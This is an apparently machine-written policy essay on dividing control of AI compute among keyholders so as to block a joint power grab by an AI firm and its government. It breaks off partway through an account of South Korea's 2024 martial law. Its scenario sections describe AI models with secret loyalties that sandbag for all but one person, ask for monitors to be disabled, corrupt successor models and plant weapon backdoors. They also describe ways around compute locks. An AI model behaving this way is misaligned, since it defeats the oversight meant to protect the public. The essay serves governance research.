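# Collusion between an AI firm and its government: who could hold the keys to AI compute that stop a joint seizure of power?

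## What a key to AI compute is and what its holder can block

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run AI models. The most capable models depend on frontier compute, which consists of clusters of many thousands of specialized chips, housed in large data centers that belong to a fairly small number of companies. One fear about very capable AI is that whoever commands such clusters could use them to seize power. Several proposals would therefore divide control of the clusters among separate parties, so that none of them could use the clusters without the consent of others. The hard case for these proposals is a joint grab, in which leaders of an AI firm and leaders of the host government's executive cooperate to seize power illegitimately. The host government is the one with legal authority over the firm and most of its data centers. Whether divided control could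 withstand a joint grab depends first on what it means to hold a key to compute and what the holder can block.

### Why compute is a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives what has become the usual account of why compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and the finished model are information, which is easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, so an authority can count them, keep them from a buyer, and locate a large cluster by its size and power draw. A few firms also control key steps in the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI treaties, notes that ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce advanced chips,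 that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, and that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

Developers need compute both to train an AI model and to run it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes compute for every task, and running many copies at once takes a great deal. A group that hoped to use AI on the scale of a state would need clusters to train the model and would still need them to run it.

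Control over compute has limits. Sastry and colleagues concede that reaching a given level of capability takes less compute each year, and that better training methods could let a developer spread one run over several smaller sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that decentralised training makes runs harder to detect and shut down, though it may also offer some protection against concentrated power. No one has a complete inventory of AI chips, either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organization Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. In practice, then, control over compute means control over its largest known concentrations.

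### Start keys, stop keys and thresholds

A key is a technical or physical power over the use of compute or of a model's weights. A start key is needed for use to begin, and a stop key halts use already under way. A keyholder is a person or body that holds either kind of key and can give or withhold consent.

In hardware, start keys and stop keys tend to merge. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block any "stop" message. In their view, the only reliable remote off-switch is a license that expires. The authority stops the chip by declining to issue the next license, so its stop key is also a start key that it must use repeatedly to keep the chip running.

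A keyholder who doesn't respond, even because she has lost her network connection, blocks use just as one who refuses does. Refusal takes effect only when the current license runs out. If licenses last a week, a group that loses the holders' consent may still have most of a week of authorized computing. Shorter licenses reduce this delay, but they also make an ordinary outage more likely to shut down a data center needlessly.

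Several keyholders need a rule for combining their decisions. The common one is a threshold rule, or k-of-n, under which any k of the n holders can authorize use. With five holders and a threshold of three, any of the ten possible groups of three can start the machines. Blocking use also takes three holders, because if only two refuse, the other three can still authorize it. In general, a blocking coalition, meaning a set of holders whose joint refusal is enough to prevent use, needs at least n − k + 1 members.

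| Rule | Holders needed to start | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more keys makes the system harder to misuse but easier to obstruct. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a group that already controls two keys needs only one more to run the machines, so the other three holders can stop it only if they all refuse. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the same group would need two more keys, and any two of the other three holders could stop it.

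### How to split a secret, and how a chip checks signatures

The simplest key is a secret number. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide such a number into shares so that no single share reveals it. A simplified 3-of-5 version works as follows.

1. Let the secret be 7, and do all arithmetic on a clock with 17 hours, so that 17 counts as 0 and 21 counts as 4.
2. A dealer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and writes down the curve f(x) = 7 + 1x + 3x². The secret is the curve's value at x = 0.
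3. The five holders receive the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. On the 17-hour clock these are 11, 4, 3, 8 and 2. The dealer destroys the curve.
4. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type. The first three holders compute 3 × 11 − 3 × 4 + 3 = 24, which on the clock is 7.

If only the first two holders cooperate, they can compute 3 × 11 − 3 × 4 = 21, which is 4 on the clock. They then know that the secret is 4 plus the third holder's share. That share could be any of the 17 possible numbers, so the secret could be too, and they know no more about it than they would with no shares. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

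Engineers already split keys among several holders outside compute governance. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable AI inference, splits a decryption key among a network of servers using a threshold scheme such as Shamir's. Each server releases its share only to a machine that has proved what code it is running. Once the key is reassembled, however, whoever has it no longer needs the holders. Threshold signing avoids this problem. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how the holders jointly produce a digital signature without anyone ever reconstructing the key. The holders can therefore refuse the next request, which a keyholder over compute would need to be able to do.

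*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the clearest step-by-step design for the chip's side. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would be spread across each AI chip, each controlling a function the chip needs to work. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer signs a license for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit and, if it is valid, raises the allowance. Every operation uses up one unit, and at zero the function stops. Each license works for only one random number, so a recorded license can't be reused. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the transistors on an NVIDIA H100, until recently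 a standard AI chip.

Petrie's basic design has a single authorizer, but a designer could instead require approval from a threshold of key holders in two ways. The first is to store five public keys in each block and raise the allowance only after three valid signatures. Keys hardwired into silicon last as long as the chip does, so this method would fix the list of holders for years. The second is for the five holders to use threshold signing to produce one ordinary signature together, which requires no change to the chip. Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties as a defense against theft of the signing key, but leaves multiparty approval of chip use to future work.

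### The proposal for multiparty control

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues sketched a proposal to distribute the "start switch" for large AI workloads among several parties, or to give it to a third party. Developers would modify the hardware and software so that a workload runs only after all the parties have signed it cryptographically, which would let them vote on and veto the riskiest training runs and inference jobs. In a domestic setting, the signers might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues cite the precedent of permissive action links, the locks that require more than one authorized person to unlock a nuclear weapon. They call the proposal speculative and suggest that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

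They also raise the best objection to multiparty control. It makes it harder for a lone actor to do something drastic, but it could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. They point to political systems where many stakeholders can block decisions, and where vetoes have obstructed even the goals the veto rules were supposed to serve.

How much the objection applies depends on how many signatures are required. Their version requires all of them, so any one holder could refuse to sign and demand concessions. If any three of five signatures are enough, it takes three holders acting together to do that, and it is not hard to imagine three with a common interest.

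The second difficulty they raise is that signers must know enough about a training run to judge it, and the details may be commercially or militarily sensitive. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, are a partial remedy. They may help a signer learn how large a run is, but they help much less with detecting a seizure of power. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that hardware checks cannot establish who benefits from a workload, and that a search for software vulnerabilities looks the same on the chip whether the aim is to repair or exploit them. A keyholder trying to stop a seizure of power would therefore have to judge mostly from events outside the data center.

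### How ready the technology is

Nobody has built multiparty control of training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. The paper rates multiparty control as speculative and reports no prototype. Its open questions include how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add.

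Some of these problems look more tractable than others. A 3-of-5 rule works even if two signatories don't respond, unlike a unanimity rule. Holders also need not approve each operation, which would limit delay. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (August 2026) separates a slow process, in which a governing body signs a license with a compute budget and an expiry date, from a fast one, in which the chip meters use against that budget without any network contact. This too is a conceptual model, but it suggests that better design could plausibly solve the delay problem. Choosing the signatories is a political problem that better chips will not solve.

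The nearest designs are Petrie's off-switches and a broader scheme called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). Ansari rates both one grade higher, as technically plausible but still needing research and development. In a flexHEG device, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second, openly designed processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the second processor, which can encrypt data, certify what the chip has done, or block an operation. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its secret keys, and designers can also have it destroy the chip's circuits.

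*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the interim report on the scheme, proposed applying the threshold rule to firmware, so that every update would need signatures from k of n authorized parties. Chips would have to install updates regularly, say every three months, or stop working. The keyholders would control the rules under which chips operate, but not necessarily each run. The 2025 report goes further and describes operating licenses that all, or a majority, of a set of governments would have to sign.

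In 2024 the flexHEG researchers reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, at under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. They were also unsure whether a nation-state could defeat the best enclosures available, which matters a great deal here because the government may be one of the parties trying to seize power. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, one ingredient of such designs, and that the chips would then take four more years to spread widely enough.

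Commercial hardware has advanced somewhat beyond what Ansari's survey describes. He wrote that confidential computing on AI chips, which shields data even from the machine's operator, did not yet work across several chips at once. Documentation from Super Protocol (2026), a vendor in this market, lists protected configurations of up to eight of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, though frontier training runs use thousands of chips.

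### Keys over training, over running and over weights

So far "use" has covered three different things, and the difference matters against a group that already has a finished model.

The holder of a key over training can block the creation of a new model. The proposal by Sastry and colleagues is mainly about this kind of key, although it also covers risky inference jobs. Once a capable model exists, refusing a training license can prevent a successor, but it can't stop people from using the existing model.

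A key over weights determines whether anyone can decrypt the model. The closest existing product is NVIDIA's attestation service, which checks that a machine is unmodified before the owner's system sends it the model's decryption key. NVIDIA says this check typically happens once, at startup, so a holder who controls only that step can prevent a launch but cannot stop a model that is already running. FlexHEG designs would keep weights encrypted from the moment of training, so that only approved chips could ever read them. A related idea is to split the weights themselves among several states. All of these protections fail if one unencrypted copy gets out, and a firm that trained its model on ordinary chips has had such a copy from the start.

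The remaining keys, those over running the model, matter most here. A group with a finished model still has to run it at scale every day, and an expiring license gives the keyholders repeated chances to refuse to renew it. But licenses restrict only chips with built-in locks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that data center chips already in circulation will keep working for a substantial period, even if every new chip comes with governance features. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of existing chips and the recall of some for retrofitting. It treats consumer graphics cards as a fairly minor concern, arguing that malicious actors would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models. That seems reasonable for terrorists, but not for people who run the firm that made the model, since they would already have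 the weights. Consumer cards would still give them only small amounts of compute, so the larger gap is the stock of unlocked data center chips.

To limit the power of whoever issues flexHEG licenses, the 2025 report suggests that chips without a valid license should fall back to a baseline set of permissions that nobody can revoke. These might include work on small clusters and running specific models, with specified safeguards, that authorities have signed as safe. Most chips intended for inference could then operate without a license. This is a sensible way to keep veto holders from becoming too powerful, but it also weakens their veto. A group whose model was on the approved list could keep running that version whatever the keyholders decided, and would need their consent only to remove the safeguards or run something new.

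## What counts as collusion between an AI firm and its government

Dividing keys among several holders helps only if the holders know when to refuse. They would have to judge mainly by how the firm and the government deal with each other, and most such dealings are ordinary. Governments buy AI systems, test them before release and sometimes order companies to do things. A definition of collusion has to separate a joint seizure of power from these ordinary dealings and from a seizure by either side alone.

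Only the leaders of the firm and the government, who may be very few, need to cooperate knowingly in a joint seizure of power. The firm's staff and the civil service can do most of the work without knowing its purpose.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the observation that even a dictator relies on soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and either may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this limit. The paper describes three risk factors, each of which assumes AI much more capable than what existed when it was written.

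AI systems have a singular loyalty when they openly obey one person or a small group. In one of the report's examples, robots replace soldiers during a crisis. Their developers trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict, so the robots would obey an illegal order in some circumstances.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden tendency to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. A chief executive might have AI researchers build it into one generation of models, which would build it into the next, until an affected model reached the military. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing. They expect it to become easier as AI takes over AI research, because there will be fewer human developers to notice.

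Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable systems, and its value depends on compute. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) AI workers. Whoever controlled these workers could use them for weapons design, hacking or political strategy.

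These factors reinforce one another. People with exclusive access to the best AI can use it to hide loyalties that weaker auditing tools will miss. A model with a secret loyalty can also underperform for everyone except the person it serves, which gives that person exclusive access to its full capabilities even if many others use it.

### Four cases that resemble a joint grab

Three tests help to tell a joint grab from its neighbors: illegitimate aim, consent and concealment.

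The aim is illegitimate if success would prevent voters, legislators and judges from using their lawful powers to remove or overrule the people involved. Consent means leaders on both sides know this aim and choose to serve it. Concealment means hiding the purpose more than the details. Defense contracts keep many details secret for good reasons, but a legislative committee or an inspector can usually still examine them. Secrecy is more worrying when it shuts out the inspectors too.

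A seizure of power by the firm's leader alone fails the consent test. Kastner's 2025 scenario for the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, is the most detailed example. In mid-2027, AI systems do most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional firm, and its CEO expects the government to take control soon. He has private use of a model that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. It tells him that it could make the firm's other models loyal to him if someone gave it access to certain databases and clusters and switched off some monitors. He tells a few submissive employees he is investigating insider threats and persuades them to arrange this. Copies of the model then retrain the firm's AI on a corrupted dataset.

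When the president sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain, the loyalty is already in place, and each model passes it on to its successor. The president later uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry, to give OpenBrain its rivals' compute. OpenBrain's AI puts back doors into the software of autonomous weapons, and the CEO ends up ruling from behind a powerless president. Officials help him at almost every step without ever knowing what they are helping with, so there is no collusion.

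When the executive seizes power alone, it acts without the firm's consent. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a president centralizes AI development on national-security grounds and reserves the best hacking tools for a small circle. When the legislature opposes him, he uses those tools to take over the military's AI systems. The researchers who built the tools need not have agreed to any of this. In an interview about the report on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson pointed out that the executive also has less to hide than a company does. A president can openly claim that military AI ought to obey the commander-in-chief and defeat objectors politically, whereas a company has no right to command an army and so must keep its control secret, possibly for years.

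A firm that obeys a lawful order has not colluded either. Such an order rests on a statute, a court can review it, and the legislature can repeal the statute. But an order in lawful form can still be part of collusion. The order that moves the rivals' compute in Kastner's scenario would be one step in a joint seizure of power if the president shared the CEO's plan.

Ordinary cooperation, such as a defense contract, meets only part of the consent test, because both sides agree to it but neither is trying to escape lawful removal. The contract may still create the means for a later seizure of power.

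| Case | Illegitimate aim? | Who consents to it? | What do they hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's leader alone | Yes | The firm's leader | The AI's loyalty, from the government too |
| Executive alone | Yes | Leaders of the executive | Sometimes very little |
| Lawful order | No | Nobody | Details, but courts can review them |
| Ordinary cooperation | No | Nobody | Details, but inspectors can see them |
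| Joint grab | Yes | Leaders of both | The purpose, from everyone who could object |

Aim and consent define collusion. Concealment is the weakest of the three tests because it is only evidence about the other two. A secret contract can be proper, and a firm and a government seizing power together could do most of their work in public by citing national security.

### Cases near the boundary

Threats make consent hard to judge. Suppose officials tell a CEO that his firm will lose its government contracts unless he hands over a model without safeguards. If he doesn't know what they want it for, the executive branch is acting alone. If he does know, and could have refused and lost the business, he is a partner, though a reluctant one. If the threat is prison or violence, it makes more sense to treat the firm as a victim. These distinctions don't affect the count of keys, because in all three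 cases the firm's key can no longer stop a seizure of power. They do affect the chance of a warning, since people at a coerced firm have a reason to alert the other keyholders, while a CEO who joined willingly would try to stop them.

A pact can also consist entirely of legal steps. A president might order robots that obey him, and a firm might sell them. Davidson told AXRP that he thinks an army of robots loyal to the president is clearly against the intention of the US Constitution, but he could not be confident that the text, read line by line, rules one out. If the president and the firm's leader both want the robots so that nobody can remove the president, the deal is a joint seizure of power even if a court upholds the contract. A keyholder instructed only to check that requests are lawful would have to approve it. A better test is whether the next president and legislature could undo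 the arrangement, though this takes political judgment and people will disagree about the answer.

Some cooperation starts out proper and changes later. Davidson and colleagues think that in the most plausible scenarios a leader at first wants much more moderate power, and that many leaders would consider a seizure only if an easy chance came up. A contract that both sides signed in good faith could therefore become part of a joint seizure of power without anyone signing anything new. Keys that expire help because each renewal gives the holders a reason to re-examine the cooperation.

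Finally, there may be no private firm. Davidson and colleagues imagine a US government program, Project Prometheus, that takes over all frontier AI development. Its director secretly makes the military's AI loyal to himself, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has robots surround the White House. This insider acts alone, but if the president had been in on the plan, it would make sense to call it a joint power grab, since the people who build the AI and the people who command the state would have combined, as they do when a firm colludes with its government.

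### What each partner supplies

The firm brings the model's weights, versions of the model without safeguards, and engineers who know how to shape a model's dispositions. It also has exclusive access from the start. Davidson told AXRP that an executive branch would have to intervene heavily in the firm's work to get the same access.

The state contributes soldiers and police, and loyal AI would reach weapons through the military's purchases. Government officials can classify a project, which hides it from journalists and most legislators. They can also supply legal cover, direct more compute to the firm and obstruct its rivals.

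Each contribution removes the other partner's main obstacle. A CEO acting alone needs a model whose secret loyalty outsiders cannot detect, and in the AXRP interview Davidson gave several reasons why this might be hard. Someone might invent a better test years later and run it on stored weights, or records of the training data might survive. The military would also use hundreds of specialized systems, and human reviewers at its contractors might notice flaws in the designs. With the executive branch as a partner, the loyalty no longer has to be hidden from the government. Officials can buy a model that openly obeys the president, or choose auditors who will not look closely.

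A firm can obstruct a president who acts alone. Davidson and colleagues count a firm's terms of service among the safeguards that a leader would find hard to remove, since a government cannot rewrite them by itself, but it can if the firm's leaders agree. They also hope that powerful actors will keep each other in check, and the AI Futures Project expects that a suitably concerned government could stop a CEO from making AI loyal to himself. Both views are reasonable when one party acts alone, but in a joint seizure of power, the firm and the government are cooperating, and they are the two parties best placed to check each other.

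### A joint grab, stage by stage

The sequence below combines steps from Davidson and colleagues and from Kastner's scenario. It assumes that there are keys over training, weights and running the model, and that the key for running the model is a license that expires.

1. **Pact.** A president and a CEO agree that the firm will supply AI that obeys the two of them, and that the president will protect the firm. They need no key. The two already meet often, so outsiders see nothing unusual.
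2. **Build-up.** The president cites a foreign rival and directs other firms' compute to the partner. If the chips need a license to work in a large cluster, the holders receive a request, which comes with a plausible national-security reason.
3. **Training.** Engineers or AI researchers build in the loyalty. A new frontier model would need the training key, and the request would look like any other. But the CEO in Kastner's scenario only fine-tunes, meaning that he gives an existing model some further training. This usually takes far less compute, and the partners might not need a license for it.
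4. **Vetting.** The military tests the model and accepts it. If separate holders control the key to the weights, they must now release it so that military machines can load the model.
5. **Deployment.** The model runs throughout the government and helps to design weapons. The partners need the running license, again and again. Software inside a drone, however, runs on the drone's own chips, which no key over data centers can reach.
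6. **Seizure.** The president ignores an election result or a court ruling, and forces under AI control deter anyone from enforcing it. The only key left to withhold is the next renewal.
7. **Consolidation.** The partners replace reluctant officials, and then some of their own allies, with AI. They still need renewals, unless they have found a way around the locks.

Keyholders have the most power between the build-up and the vetting, when every request still has an innocent explanation. By the time of the seizure the evidence is clear, but refusing a renewal won't disarm weapons already in the field. It could still deprive the partners of the AI that administers the state, which might be enough to stop them if they have already dismissed the people who used to do that work. Keyholders who want to prevent the seizure itself would have to refuse on suspicion, and they would sometimes be wrong.

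### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a firm and its government forming a joint body without plotting to seize power. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the firm. The White House also worries that the firm is becoming too powerful. Officials expand an existing contract to create an Oversight Committee made up of company leaders and several government employees. They consider replacing the CEO but back off after employees protest. Researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4, others reply that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to continue using it.

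This is ordinary cooperation. The government announces it publicly, both sides agree to it, and nobody on the committee is trying to escape the law. But about ten people now make the decisions that the firm and the state used to make separately. If continued use required six votes out of ten, the four objectors were one short of the five needed to block it. Under the same rule, four objectors could not stop six members who wanted to seize power.

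The committee also removes an outside check on the firm, which a count of votes would not show. Before the committee existed, officials who distrusted the firm could act from outside. Afterward they share responsibility for its decisions, and when the newer Agent-5 starts producing impressive results, the committee is "jubilant" and gives it more autonomy. In a different ending of the scenario, a similar committee holds power after the danger from the AI has passed. The AI Futures Project has since called that extreme concentration of power a less-than-desirable part of the ending. The means for a joint seizure of power can end up with one small group even if nobody intends to seize power.

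### Would the two sides collude?

One reason for doubt is that someone may leak the plan. Davidson told AXRP that if a lab informed its staff it was planning a coup and asked them to keep quiet, the news would get out. A joint plan involves two organizations, so more people could discover it. But the risk of a leak depends on how many people the plan needs, and it may need very few if AI does the engineering. The AI Futures Project adds that bringing in more conspirators can reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. For example, a security chief who joins the plan is no longer a potential whistleblower.

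A better reason for doubt is that the partners cannot trust each other. The political scientist Milan Svolik argued in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that dictators and their allies generally face this problem. They agree to share power, but no independent authority can enforce the agreement, so the allies' ability to rebel is the main restraint on the dictator. AI could take that ability away. Davidson and colleagues warn that after a coup, a leader could replace even the closest allies with loyal AI systems.

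Suppose, for illustration, that each partner values total control at 100, an equal share at 50 and defeat at zero. While each needs the other, a partner who cheats wrecks the plan and gets nothing, so both cooperate. Once AI can do the other partner's job, cheating might succeed. If the chance of success is above 50 percent, cheating is worth more than an equal share, so a partner has an incentive to strike first. Both partners can work this out before they start.

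Each also has reason to fear the other. The president must rely on the firm's engineers, who could secretly make the AI loyal to the CEO. The CEO has no army, and a state that holds the AI's weights may not need him for long. The AI Futures Project cites the precedent of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose nuclear proliferation.

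This problem makes a pact less likely, but there are two ways around it. One is overconfidence, since each partner may join expecting to betray the other rather than be betrayed. The public would gain little from such a betrayal, because it would only replace two rulers with one.

Technology might also supply the enforcement that a deal between the firm and the government to seize power would otherwise lack. The partners could train AI that obeys only orders both have signed, if they could verify that the training was honest. They could also put a lock on the compute that needs two keys, one held by the firm and one by the executive. This lock protects the public against either party acting alone, but it could make a joint seizure of power more stable by guaranteeing that neither partner can cut the other out.

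*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, gives another reason to take collusion seriously. It models an organization in which an owner relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The worker can bribe the supervisor to hide bad news, and to prevent this the owner must make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe. In a joint seizure of power, the public is the owner, the executive is the supervisor and the firm is the worker. The bribe is a share in control of the state, and the public probably could not offer an honest executive a reward to match it. But Tirole's model assumes that the supervisor and the worker keep their bargain, and Svolik's argument gives conspirators reason to doubt that their partners will do so.

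Nobody seems to have estimated the probability of a joint seizure of power separately. Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was perhaps 10 percent, and called the number "very made up." Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI itself does not take over, and say the figure would be higher if it included groups. These are informed guesses, and they support only the conclusion that designers of a key system should not assume the firm and the executive branch will oppose each other.

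### How independent the two sides are in late 2026

In the United States, the firms and the executive currently disagree in public about regulation, and their stated positions do not reflect a common plan. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for binding limits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the government have authority to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," a way for large firms to burden small ones. President Trump had already called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax," according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

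AI firms and the US government work together closely, mostly through voluntary arrangements. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced agreements on May 5 under which several developers give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, access to new models before release. An executive order on June 2 went further. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step.

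The framework behind the order is confidential. In a letter on September 9, ARI (2026) and other AI policy advocates asked the president to publish it. Outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers and the firms are independent of each other if they cannot read the rules. Early access is still a sensible way to find dangerous capabilities, and there are good reasons to keep some test methods secret.

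On September 29 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the one-page accord commits each firm to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the whole process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling the firms to press ahead and "police yourselves."

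The auditor is the only outsider among the four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so the choice seems to rest with each firm. This keeps the auditor independent of the executive, which would help against an executive acting alone, but it is unclear how independent the auditor is of the firm that hires it.

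The executive branch is responsible for overseeing the accord. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump would name someone to oversee it. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force," which Crowell & Moring describes as an interagency body that will coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Gizmodo reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed no new law on the matter by December 2.

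The two sides also depend on each other economically. ABC News reports that AI has been a major driver of recent US growth and that Trump has made deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to their success. Close contact between a government and the makers of a dangerous technology is normal, and none of this is evidence of a plot, but it does mean that the executive and the firms hold nearly all the formal power over frontier AI in the country. Amodei's proposal, if Congress adopted it, would give the government a stop key it now lacks. How much that key would help prevent a joint seizure of power depends on whether its holder answers to the president.

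## Why domestic keys fall together, and which might not

A regulator who answers to the president could not stop a president who had made a pact with the firm. The case for giving keys to outsiders extends this worry to every possible holder inside the host state. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Keys protect the public only if their holders fail separately.
2. A pact between the leaders of the firm and the executive is a common cause, meaning a single event that takes the firm's keys and the executive's keys at once.
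3. Every other domestic holder depends on the firm or the executive.
4. Therefore, no set of domestic holders can block a joint grab.

The conclusion follows only if a holder who depends on the partners will eventually approve whatever they ask for, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### How a pact changes the odds

A made-up example shows how much a common cause matters. Suppose five domestic holders share control of frontier compute under a 3-of-5 rule: the firm's chief executive, its board, a regulator, the defense ministry and a legislative committee. A holder falls if it would approve a request that serves a seizure of power, whether out of ambition, fear or ignorance. Assume each has a 10 percent chance of falling in a given period, since nobody has measured the real chances.

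If the holders fall independently, their probabilities multiply. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so exactly three fall with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent. Exactly four fall with probability 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.045 percent, and all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. The probability that at least three fall is the sum of these, about 0.86 percent.

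A 5 percent chance of a pact that gives the partners every key except the legislative committee's would raise the overall risk almost sevenfold. If there is a pact, the partners have four keys and need only three, so the risk is 100 percent. If there is none, the risk is still 0.86 percent. The overall risk is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or 5.8 percent.

The final case adds two foreign holders, each with the same 10 percent risk. The chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and the chance that both fall is 1 percent. If the rule requires one foreign holder as well as three domestic ones, the overall risk is 5.8 percent × 0.19, or 1.1 percent. If it requires both foreign holders, the risk is 0.06 percent.

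| Consent needed | Risk if there is a pact | Risk if there is none | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 domestic holders | 100% | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 100% | 0.046% | 5.0% |
| All 5 | 10% | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 3 of 5, including the legislative committee | 10% | 0.52% | 1.0% |
| Any 3 of 5, plus one of two foreign holders | 19% | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Any 3 of 5, plus both foreign holders | 1% | 0.009% | 0.06% |

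Raising the threshold from three to four barely helps, because a pact supplies four keys. Unanimity helps a great deal, because the partners then need the legislative committee too, but it also lets any single holder block legitimate work. A 3-of-5 rule under which the committee must be one of the three brings the risk down to 1.0 percent, slightly lower than adding one of two foreign holders does. In this arithmetic, requiring a holder whom the pact does not reach lowers the risk, whether or not that holder is foreign.

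The result depends on three assumptions about independence. First, without a pact, one holder's fall does not make another's more likely. Second, a pact leaves the committee's risk at 10 percent. Third, a pact also leaves each foreign holder's risk at 10 percent, and the two foreign holders fall independently of each other. The second assumption is the least safe. If the president's party controls the committee, a pact might raise the committee's risk to 50 percent, which would raise the overall risk under unanimity from 0.5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

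The first premise is therefore too strong. The holders don't all have to fail separately, as long as one holder whose consent is essential stays out of the pact. Even keys that would fall together in a pact can still stop a chief executive or a president who acts alone.

### South Korea's martial law as a test

South Korea's brief martial law in December 2024 is the best recent test of whether domestic institutions can stop their own executive. The president and his commanders tried to shut down the legislature of a rich democracy, and the trials since then have produced an unusually full record of who obeyed. No AI firm took part, so it was not a joint seizure of power.

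President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:29 p.m. on December 3. The Constitutional Court's ruling (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025) describes what followed. Police blocked access to the National Assembly. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon ordered the army's special warfare command to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before they had a quorum. His defense minister told the counterintelligence commander to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders, for possible arrest. Some lawmakers entered by climbing over walls, and others never got in.

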